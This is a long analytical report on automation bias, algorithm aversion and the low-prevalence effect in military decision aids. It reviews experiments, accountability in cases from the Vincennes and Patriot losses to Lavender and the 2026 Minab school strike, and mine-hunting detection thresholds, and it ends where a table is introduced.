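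Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed an average of 0.18 of them. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although checking the gauges or map would have shown that each was wrong. Only one student followed none of them, and almost a quarter followed all six.

The aid still improved the total score. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 events out of 100, compared with 84 for the others. Subtracting the scores for ordinary events shows that, on the 12 events where the aid failed, aided students got fewer than 6 right and the others almost 12. Whether such an aid is worth having depends on how serious those 12 events are, because several extra correct responses to routine gauge readings would not make up for a missed engine fire.

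On average, the students thought the aid was about 82% reliable when it was 94% reliable, so overconfidence in it does not explain their errors well. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. An analyst who knows the software's error rate may therefore still treat checking as the software's job.

The participants were students in a laboratory, and no lives were at stake. But the experiment is unusually good evidence of bias because accurate instruments on the same screen showed the right answer. Many later studies lack such a clear right answer.

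### Advice that nobody can check

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how people respond to a robot's advice in a simulated drone war. Participants saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, with a symbol marking each place as enemy or civilian. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard the robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot introduced itself as fallible, but it did not analyse the images and agreed or disagreed with participants at random.

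The first experiment involved 135 students, and the second involved 423 people recruited online. When the robot disagreed with them, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second. After a disagreement, accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second. A machine that gave its opinion in a text box was almost as persuasive as a humanoid robot with facial expressions and gestures.

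Participants in the experiment had to remember a symbol they had seen for less than a second, and their average confidence in their first answer was only about 55 out of 100. They could not look again, and nobody told them that the advice was random. It can be reasonable under those conditions to defer to a machine that seems more capable, so the figures do not mean that two-thirds of officers would kill on a machine's advice. People who stuck to their answer had initially been more confident in it. Participants were also less willing to abandon an identification of civilians than one of enemies. The experiment is most relevant to an analyst who has seen little of the evidence herself and has no record of how often the software is right.

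Knowledge of AI affects how much people defer to a machine, but not linearly. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received advice, randomly correct or incorrect, from a human analyst or an algorithm, and could change their answer.

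People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of switching after advice from the algorithm. The chance was highest, at 25%, among people with a moderate background and lowest, at 16%, among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. People also switched more often when the task was harder or when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested.

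The curve measures switching, which is the right choice when someone's first answer was wrong and the algorithm's advice was good. The participants were also poor at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five in untimed practice rounds, where guessing would have produced 2.5, so many had little reason to prefer their own judgement. The study suggests that a short introduction to AI could make staff more deferential, but it compared people with different backgrounds and did not test the effect of a course.

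### Experiments with soldiers and cadets

About half of the studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) acknowledged the limits of recruiting laypeople for tasks outside their expertise. Recent military experiments deal with part of this problem, and their results differ from what many critics of targeting software expected.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, used a replica of a real decision-support system for military targeting. Its abstract, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel showed algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. The aversion was stronger when an attack would cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary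 Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. Giving participants more detail removed the difference. The team found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is one study with clear limitations.

This is the best evidence so far against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes, but it does not show that they check proposals well. A person can be wary of software in general and still fail to tell its good recommendations from its bad ones, like the reviewer who rejects every second cue. More detail may make people approve more machine-generated strikes, but that is an improvement only if the additional strikes are lawful and the cues behind them are correct.

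Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, came closer to measuring that ability. In May 2025 they gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice only, and after adjusting for differences between the groups, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

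Cadets also paid more attention than the civilians to how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6% of cases when the adviser was described as still undergoing tests. Among the civilians, the description made almost no difference.

The researchers think military education and familiarity with AI may explain the cadets' performance, but they did not test this directly. The civilians took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it three years later. The cadets were better at recognising the aircraft, identifying 77% correctly during practice compared with 52% for the civilians, though the researchers adjusted for this. Cadets are not experienced officers, and a survey that typically lasted 12 minutes is very different from a day of targeting in the Iran campaign.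 The test also measured only commission errors, because participants never had to notice something an adviser had failed to mention.

In Australia in 2024, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues asked participants whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with and without a commercial system that labels people, vehicles and buildings on a screen. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* reports that the labels had no significant effect in simple scenes where people trusted what they saw. This fits the other experiments, in which people relied on advice more when they were unsure. It also suggests that labels would have more influence in the most worrying case, when a blurred object might be a launcher or a load of pipes.

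Soldiers' own accounts are more reassuring, but they are weaker evidence because people may not know when advice has influenced them, and few would admit to following it without thinking. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, participants often questioned whether a computer could understand morality. None of those with a robot adviser said they had followed its advice blindly.

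### Rejecting good advice

Algorithm aversion can lead people to use force wrongly when a machine recommends restraint. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the American cruiser *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. Distrust can also do harm when it leads an analyst to hold fire, because a real launcher may be left free to fire on a town.

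Kahn and colleagues report that cadets failed to follow correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. These figures probably exaggerate the problem. Each cadet completed five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44% of them, which gives roughly 520 trials with advice, and the analysis covers 516. The analysis therefore appears to include trials in which the algorithm agreed with a cadet's correct first answer, leaving nothing to change. The researchers also warn that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer. The Israeli result is better evidence of aversion because it compares responses to information from a human and from a machine.

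In the same shift, a person might approve wrong cues that look familiar and reject correct ones that look strange. Training that simply tells her to trust the software less could reduce the first error but increase the second.

### Rare mistakes are harder to catch

Better software produces fewer wrong cues, but the remaining ones may be harder to find. People miss an object more often when it appears rarely than when it appears frequently, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. When untrained people search images for an object that appears in 10% of them or fewer, they can miss it 40% of the time or more, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

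Expertise does not remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies showing it in trained radiologists and American airport screeners. These professionals also look for targets that are much rarer than those in most laboratory experiments. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put the prevalence of targets in cancer screening and baggage checks well below 1%.

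People may miss rare targets partly because their attention lapses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and concluded that mind wandering caused most misses of the rarer targets. If that is right, telling analysts to look harder will do little to help them in the fourth hour of a shift when every cue so far has been correct.

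The effect could weaken human checks both when analysts search raw images for targets the software missed and when they look for the occasional bad cue, because in each case they are looking for something rare. The evidence for bad cues is less direct, since most of these experiments involved finding objects in pictures, not judging recommendations. But a review quoted by Kahn and colleagues supports the comparison, as it found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

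Suppose 10 in 100 cues are wrong and the analyst catches 30% of them, so she approves 70 wrong cues in every 1,000. If an upgrade reduced the wrong cues to 1 in 100, she would approve 7 per 1,000 if she still caught 30%, or 10 if she stopped noticing them altogether. The upgraded software would be safer in both cases. But her check would now prevent at most 3 wrong approvals per 1,000 cues, and an army that relied on that check to justify more strikes could lose much of the upgrade's benefit.

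### What reduces the errors

Ordering people to check a machine's recommendations has often worked poorly. In a second experiment, Skitka tested 144 students on the same flight task, some alone and some in two-person crews. Skitka told one group that they could verify the aid's instructions and another that they had to. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the participants saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

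Only the training about errors clearly worked. Students who received it followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for those who learned only that they could verify. The order to verify, the on-screen reminder and the second crew member made no significant difference, and none of the measures reduced omission errors. A rule that two people must approve each strike may therefore add less protection than it seems to, especially if both look at the same screen and each expects the other to notice a mistake.

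Some evidence supports asking people to make their own judgement before they see a machine's advice. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which measures that made people think more analytically reduced overtrust. They suggest giving people time to think before the AI makes its recommendation, or showing the recommendation only on request. But participants in their own experiment committed to an answer first, and most still reversed it when the robot disagreed. The experiment had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so it is unclear whether committing helped. An analyst is more likely to keep her first judgement when she has good evidence for it. Recording that judgement would also let an investigator see whether she changed her mind because of the software.

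Her first judgement may not be fully independent, though. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its mistakes after the researchers took it away. An analyst who has spent months with software that confuses pipes with launch tubes may start to confuse them herself, so a reviewer who has never used the system would be a better check.

Software can also indicate when its confidence is low. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* compared two image classifiers, both 80% accurate, one of which was better at assessing its own reliability and determining when to request help. In the first round, people accepted fewer of that classifier's mistakes and intervened less often when it was right. Each round had only eight participants, so the result is promising but far from settled. These warnings also would not help people catch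 mistakes that the software makes with high confidence.

A supervisor could address the rarity of errors more directly by inserting cues known to be wrong and telling the analyst afterwards whether she caught them. In the closest test from the search research, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues tried seven ways of helping people find rare objects. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that neither slowing people down nor having them search in pairs helped. Short bursts in which the target appeared often, with feedback, increased detection but also increased false alarms. The equivalent for the analyst would be rejecting more good cues. Planting errors would also require a reliable safeguard to stop a test cue from reaching a weapon.

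Rewards can also help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when the rewards for different targets were unequal, though a target's frequency still had more influence. An army that praises analysts only for the number of targets they approve rewards them for approving recommendations, not for finding the rare errors.

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied how accountability affected professional pilots in a flight simulator. Pilots whom the researchers made accountable for their performance did not do significantly better than the others. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The threat of an inquiry may therefore do little to make operators check more carefully, even if it makes them easier to blame.

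The same pilots often "remembered" seeing expected cues that had not been present. After a bad strike, an analyst might sincerely describe evidence that was never on her screen.

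## Who was held to account when machine-aided targeting went wrong?

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Sailors had told their captain that the aircraft was descending towards them, but the ship's recordings showed that it had been climbing the whole time. The crew made the same kind of error as the pilots who remembered cues that had never appeared.

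### The *Vincennes* and Flight 655

The cruiser *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles at them. Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport, while the cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the American military's investigation, compared the crew's statements with the Aegis tapes. The tapes showed a plane climbing steadily in a commercial air corridor and sending the kind of code that airliners use, although military aircraft can use such codes too. A calm reader could have worked out from this data that the plane was civilian, but that is a narrower finding than the claim by Kahn and colleagues that Aegis had identified it as civilian.

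One operator reported a code associated with Iran's F-14 fighters. Fogarty thought the operator had left his equipment pointed at the airport, where it probably picked up a military plane on the ground. A sailor looked through a timetable of commercial flights but missed Flight 655, which had left 27 minutes late. Others called out that the aircraft was losing height. The large displays in front of the captain did not show altitude, so operators had to read it from small screens and compare successive numbers to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

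In a 1992 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Kristen Dotterway suggested another possible cause of that mistake. During the encounter, the network gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a distant American aircraft, which was descending. Anyone who looked up the old number would have seen accurate data about the wrong plane. If she is right, the system's design was partly to blame, along with the people who misread it.

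Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. He told his superior in the Gulf, who agreed with his plan but told him to warn the aircraft first. The crew sent several warnings on a military frequency that an airliner could not receive, and Flight 655 did not answer those sent on the civilian one. Commander David Carlson, on the nearby frigate *Sides*, watched the same aircraft and judged it no threat. His ship was not fighting gunboats at the time, but his judgement shows that the available data could support the right conclusion.

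Fogarty concluded that stress and an unconscious distortion of data might have played a major role, and recommended that nobody be punished. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, wanted a letter of censure for the officer who coordinated the ship's air defences. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci overruled him. Rogers later received the Legion of Merit for his time in command. The victims' families waited eight years for a settlement from the United States, which admitted no fault.

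The Pentagon published a redacted version of Fogarty's report within seven weeks, which was quick compared with later cases. But several years passed before Admiral William Crowe, who had been the country's most senior officer at the time, publicly confirmed that the cruiser was in Iranian waters when it fired. Leniency towards sailors who had a few minutes to interpret a confusing screen is easier to defend than leniency over the decisions that put the ship there, which Carlson criticised in 1989 as too aggressive.

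### Patriot batteries in Iraq

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that can fire automatically or wait for an operator's approval. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots destroyed two allied aircraft after crews trusted incorrect information from the system. On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Between these incidents, an American F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot radar that he mistook for an enemy one, but nobody was hurt.

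The system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the crew believed their own battery was under attack. Britain's Ministry of Defence summarised its board of inquiry's findings in 2004. The board found that the crew had about one minute to decide, and that they had learned in training to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado based on its path.

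They also had little to check the classification against. Friendly aircraft carry a transponder that answers a coded radio query, but the Tornado's had probably failed. The battery lacked the codes for a second type of query. Its communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew lacked wider information about air traffic. The software's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were also too broad, because they reflected many missiles from around the world instead of the threat from Iraq.

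Two Patriot units mistook the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the headquarters ordered a battery to make its launchers ready. Because the battery was in automatic mode, that order let it fire without a separate command to attack. A human was formally part of the process, but may not have realised which decision was the last one.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a January 2005 report. It counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Even a classifier that mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile would raise about four false alarms over that many flights, almost half the number of real missiles. The board criticised the identification equipment's poor performance and Patriot's largely automatic operation, and asked for operators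 to have more control.

Neither government is publicly known to have punished anyone for the three deaths. The British board was asked to establish causes rather than assign blame, and it had no power over an American battery. The soldiers who fired on the Tornado have a strong excuse, since they followed their training and had only a minute to question it. But other people sent the battery to war without its radios or approved the classification criteria, and the published summary explains what they got wrong without requiring any of them to answer for it.

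Reform was also slow. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. He thought the army still had not given crews the expertise to supervise the system properly.

### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The 1988 and 2003 inquiries each examined the destruction of a particular aircraft. The allegations about Gaza concern a method of selecting thousands of targets, and no investigator has publicly traced a particular death to a particular machine recommendation.

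The Israeli army's Gospel system recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and its Lavender system marks people. Aviv Kochavi, the army's former chief of staff, told *Yedioth Ahronoth* in 2023 that one system had produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 war, whereas the army had previously produced about 50 a year. Other reporting identifies that system as Gospel. Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from an April 2024 report by the journalist Yuval Abraham for *+972 Magazine* and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers.

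His sources said that, at its peak, Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Staff checked a sample of several hundred and found the system right about 90% of the time. About two weeks into the war, the army then approved using its lists without a full review of each name. The reported 20-second reviews were mainly to confirm that a target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their military wings. At that pace, one analyst could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

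If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. That figure is only an illustration, because the sample may not have represented the list, and the army did not attack everyone on it. The rate also depends on who counts as a militant, and the sources said the army changed its mind about that. They said the system could flag police officers, relatives of militants and people who had been given a militant's old phone. Checking that a target is male would catch almost none of those errors.

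The Israeli military denies that it uses AI to identify militants. It told the *Guardian* that it does not use AI to predict who is a militant either, and it called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also denied having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It had been more open about Gospel, stating in November 2023 that it aimed for a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the identification made by a person. A high rate of agreement would be reassuring only if analysts reached their own conclusions first, because an analyst who copies the machine also agrees with it every time.

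The part of the denial about prediction is hard to accept as worded. *+972* reported that the head of the AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University in 2023 on a machine-learning tool that found people who resembled known members of Hamas. The claim about 20-second reviews is less certain because it rests on anonymous officers who had direct experience but may have described only some teams or some weeks of the war. The army holds the logs that could settle the question.

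If the officers' account is right, it should be easier to identify a responsible person here than in the Patriot case. A commander who accepts a list after learning that one name in ten is wrong makes a decision that an inquiry can examine, and has far more time to make it than an air-defence crew does. No Israeli inquiry into that decision is publicly known. The ICC's 2024 arrest warrants for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and former defence minister Yoav Gallant mainly concern the deprivation of food and other essentials, not targeting software.

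Israel has acted quickly in other cases. In April 2024 its drones killed seven workers from the charity World Central Kitchen after soldiers misidentified their convoy. Within days the army dismissed two officers and reprimanded several commanders. Such a quick response is unusual. Action on Armed Violence, a London research group, examined 52 reported Israeli investigations into alleged abuses in the war and found in 2025 that 46 had ended without a finding of fault or had produced no result.

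### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab while between 170 and 264 pupils were there. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's reporting, reports two missiles and more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports three missiles on the compound and at least 165 deaths.

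The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound, and American records still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that the change of use had been visible for years. Walls and entrances seem to have separated the school from the base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. One analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

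The military therefore had almost seven years to correct the entry. Time became short in the last days of February because the administration wanted an overwhelming first attack, which planners hoped would paralyse Iran's forces before Tehran could respond. But the building was a fixed target, so someone could have looked at a current image weeks earlier. The provincial governor, cited by Amnesty International, said the missiles struck about an hour after the operation began.

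Another check came from the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut them by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine but were never compulsory, and the officials could not tell whether one would have raised doubts about the school.

### What AI did and did not do at Minab

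The officials say the site went into Maven with its old classification. In that respect, the software repeated an error that people had made and failed to correct. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack a school. Admiral Cooper maintains that humans made the final decisions throughout the campaign.

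Claims of a larger role for AI depend on unnamed officials describing an unpublished report. The officials allege that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. They also say Maven cut the time spent on target lists from hours to minutes. The school site "emerged" as a recommended target for the first day, but that wording does not make clear whether software ranked it highly or planners picked it from a list.

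Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting defects in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The company and the officials could both be right, because a tool can work as designed while its users wrongly believe it performs a check. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and that the function has already caught some anomalies. Such a check was evidently feasible, but adding it later does not show that anyone had asked for it before the strike.

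A second allegation is that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was out of date. It comes from Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), an Iranian state outlet's version of a CNN report. If it is true, the commanders disregarded a correct warning, which is much harder to excuse than misplaced trust in Maven. Both accounts could be true if the warnings were in the database but never reached the staff who used the targeting software.

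The United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran described another error. It found that the United States had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site, according to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Catching a false report of a commander's location requires different checks from catching an outdated label on a building, and different people would be responsible for each error. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders cannot be sure which mistake led to the strike or whether both did.

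### The investigations so far

An initial American inquiry concluded by early March that the United States was probably responsible for the strike. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued then that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Cooper then ordered a fuller investigation, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a July CNN report that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review of the strike. Bloomberg's sources said that by September the main investigation had been nearly complete for several months.

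The Pentagon does not appear to have published it by early December, and no one is publicly known to have been penalized. Cooper promised Congress in May to be transparent. President Trump first suggested that Iran was to blame, then said in June that nobody had attacked the school on purpose, and in July doubted that anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

On 17 September the UN mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. It said the United States had been aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and had acted recklessly. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than proof in a criminal court, and lawyers disagree about whether recklessness would be enough at the ICC. The White House did not answer the finding in detail. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the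 Minab school strike*, its spokeswoman said that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case. Recklessness is the hardest part to prove from outside because it depends on what particular people knew. An old satellite image proves that the facts were available, but not that the officer who approved the strike had seen it. The records that could prove this are in the Pentagon.

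Iran has also begun legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries and is considering a case at the ICC, according to *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), an article in the Russian state outlet Sputnik that relays Press TV. Immunity will be an obstacle in the national courts. Iran is not a member of the ICC, so it would have to accept the court's jurisdiction, and that might expose its own officials to prosecution. The UN report that accused the United States also found that Iranian authorities had committed crimes against humanity against protesters.

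### Wrong targets without machines

Looking only at machine-aided failures would make machines seem worse than they are. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), published by West Point's Modern War Institute, describes an error that involved no targeting software. In August 2009, Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was following his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He gave permission to fire, and his men shot two fellow Rangers.

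Both survived, though one nearly lost his sight. Ramos had several human sources, and they all pointed to the same wrong conclusion. They may not have been independent, since men who have just heard that the enemy is close are likely to see an enemy when something moves. Ramos thinks software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He still opposes letting machines decide in close combat, arguing that judging people's intentions there requires more than computation.

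Ramos's error weakens the claim that a person's involvement prevents mistakes of this kind, though it does not settle which of the two is safer. In his case, it was clear who had decided, and he told his commander straight away that the decision and the responsibility were his. A lieutenant colonel who approves the two-hundredth entry on a list that three organisations helped to compile cannot say that as convincingly.

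Human error can also lead to disciplinary action. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The crew had matched a verbal description to the wrong building. When the aircraft changed position, its targeting equipment pointed correctly at the intended building, but the crew kept targeting the hospital. The military released a redacted report about seven months later and disciplined 16 people, including a general. It brought no criminal charges, and the charity complained that the punishments were too light and the inquiry was not independent.

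### Why so few people faced consequences

| Case | Where the evidence places the fault | What the public can read | Known penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Misread data, poor displays, and the decision to fire | A redacted inquiry report | None, after Carlucci withdrew the one letter of censure |
| Patriot, 2003 | Classification criteria, training, missing radios and faulty identification equipment | Summaries of official reviews | None |
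| Lavender and Gospel, from 2023 | Disputed, but on the officers' account with commanders who accepted lists after a sample check | Press interviews and official denials | None over the software |
| Minab, 2026 | A stale record, a rushed plan, staff cuts and reliance on Maven, according to officials | A UN report and press accounts of an unreleased inquiry | None |

The claim that nobody was at fault is most plausible for the crew that shot down the Tornado, but it does not extend to the whole Patriot programme. It fits the other cases badly because careful people could have foreseen those deaths. At Minab, an analyst saw the truth years before the strike. In Gaza, if the officers are right, the army measured the error rate and went ahead.

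Fault was spread among many people in the Patriot losses and at Minab. Officials cited by Bloomberg describe Minab as an accumulation of smaller decisions, not one catastrophic choice. But Kunduz also involved several layers of command and a long series of errors, and the military still disciplined 16 people. Shared fault makes an inquiry harder and may make each person's penalty small, but it doesn't explain why no one was disciplined for the Patriot losses or Minab.

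Closed records are the main obstacle to accountability in Gaza and have become an obstacle at Minab. The *Vincennes* case suggests that opening records may not be enough. Fogarty had tapes that proved the crew had misread their screens, and the public saw much of what he found, but the defence secretary still dropped the only reprimand.

That leaves the people with the power to pursue a case. In 1988 they looked at the facts and chose not to punish anyone. Some of their reasons may have been sound, because sailors who fear punishment are less likely to tell investigators the truth, and three minutes is very little time. Those reasons do not justify sparing the officials who choose a deadline, cut a review team or accept an error rate, because they have days or months to think. None of these officials is publicly known to have faced a penalty in any of the four cases. In the Minab case, the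 defence secretary who cut the civilian-harm teams heads the department investigating the strike.

Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone predicts that the operator nearest to the failure will take the blame, and these cases only partly support it. Fogarty's report protected the reputation of Aegis by finding that the system had worked and the crew had made errors. But neither the operators nor anyone above them was formally punished. The families in Minab have so far been given no official explanation and no one to blame, and Iran's lawsuits may not produce an explanation if courts decide that the United States is immune.

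## How does unmanned mine detection lead to later action?

The people in those cases acted on a report that an enemy was present. In naval mine hunting, acting on a report that nothing is there can be more dangerous. For example, an officer may open a channel to shipping because an unmanned survey found no mines. If the software missed one, a tanker may hit it long after the people who ran the survey have left.

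### From sonar contact to explosion

Navies remove mines in two main ways. A minesweeper tows gear that cuts mines loose from their moorings or sets them off by imitating a ship's noise and magnetic field, so nobody has to find each mine first. Mine hunters look for individual mines and deal with them one at a time, in four stages.

| Stage | Vehicle and sensor | What the software does | What people decide |
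|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Underwater vehicle or robotic boat with sonar, or a helicopter with a laser for mines near the surface | Marks objects that stand out from their surroundings | Where to search, how closely to space the tracks, and how readily the software should raise an alert |
| Classification | Usually the same sonar images | Scores each object as mine-like or not | Which contacts deserve a closer look |
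| Identification | Second vehicle with a camera or short-range sonar, or a diver | Guides the vehicle back to the contact and may suggest a type of mine | Whether the object is a mine, and what kind |
| Neutralisation | Remotely operated vehicle with an explosive charge, or a diver | Helps to steer the vehicle | Whether, when and how to destroy the object |

During detection, the vehicle sends out pulses of sound, and a computer turns the echoes into a picture of the seabed. A mine lying on flat sand appears as a bright patch with a dark shadow behind it, where the sound could not reach. The chance of spotting it varies with its distance from the vehicle, and many sonars have a blind strip directly underneath. *Fully Automated MCM Missions with Heterogeneous Autonomous Assets During REP(MUS)22 and DYMS22* (Pailhas, Furfaro and colleagues, 2023), a paper from NATO's maritime research centre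 in Italy, describes software that accounts for both when planning the vehicle's tracks.

An oil drum may be classified as a mine-like contact, because at that stage an object only has to look enough like a mine to justify a second visit. Identifying the object usually requires a much closer sensor. The NATO team's second vehicle carried an acoustic camera, which makes pictures from sound and has a maximum range of 15 metres, or 5 metres in its sharper mode.

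Deccan Herald's *Strait of Hormuz mines*, which draws on Reuters reporting from April 2026, explains that when an unmanned system detects a mine-like object, the data typically goes to a crew outside the minefield, who identify the object and choose how to neutralise it. They might use Archerfish, a torpedo-shaped device about two metres long that carries a charge and sends video back through a cable, so the operator can look at the object again before destroying it.

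### What the alert threshold trades off

Automatic target recognition (ATR) software for mines detects and classifies objects in sonar images. Many recent versions use neural networks, which engineers train on images of mines and harmless objects. The network scores each object by how closely it resembles the mines in its training images, and the software issues an alert if the score passes a threshold that somebody has chosen.

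Lowering the detection threshold catches more mines but also flags more rocks, drums and fish, the same trade-off the lorry commander faced. Some rocks look more like a typical mine than a half-buried mine does, so no threshold can eliminate both missed mines and false alarms. Engineers can train better networks, but they have few images of real mines to train them on. Australian defence scientists are trying to make up the shortage with synthetic images, according to Defence Science and Technology Group's *Minehunting robots get smart* (2020).

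A missed mine can sink a ship, whereas a false alarm usually wastes time and perhaps an explosive charge. This is a good reason to set the detection threshold low, as long as people and vehicles can keep up with the alerts. Each alert may require a slow return visit, and divers who investigate false alarms still face the dangers of the minefield.

Engineers can also filter the alerts. Pailhas and colleagues had their software estimate the quality of each sonar image, and found that discarding contacts from poor images cut false alarms by about 20% but slightly reduced the share of real targets that the software classified correctly. The filter is fairly safe if the vehicle goes back to take a better image. If the contacts are just dropped from the list, the worst-surveyed parts of the seabed may look the safest.

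### A thousand objects on the seabed

Suppose a shipping channel contains 1,000 objects large enough to appear on sonar, and 10 of them are mines. The detection software finds 90% of the mines and wrongly flags 5% of the 990 harmless objects. On average, it produces about 59 alerts, of which 9 are mines, so roughly five in six alerts are false even though the software is right about 95% of the harmless objects.

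An operator then checks the alerts. She keeps 95% of the real mines and 10% of the false alarms, leaving about 8.6 mines and 5 harmless objects for the next stage, where a camera may rule out the harmless objects. But neither her check nor the camera can recover the mine that the software never flagged. An operator could search the original images for it, but people tend to miss such rare targets.

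Each mine has an 85.5% chance of getting through both checks (0.90 × 0.95). If the misses are independent, the chance that all ten get through is 0.855¹⁰, or about 21%. So even if the navy destroys every mine the operator kept, there is about a 79% chance that at least one remains.

The next table changes the threshold, the operator's workload and the number of searches. All the figures are invented.

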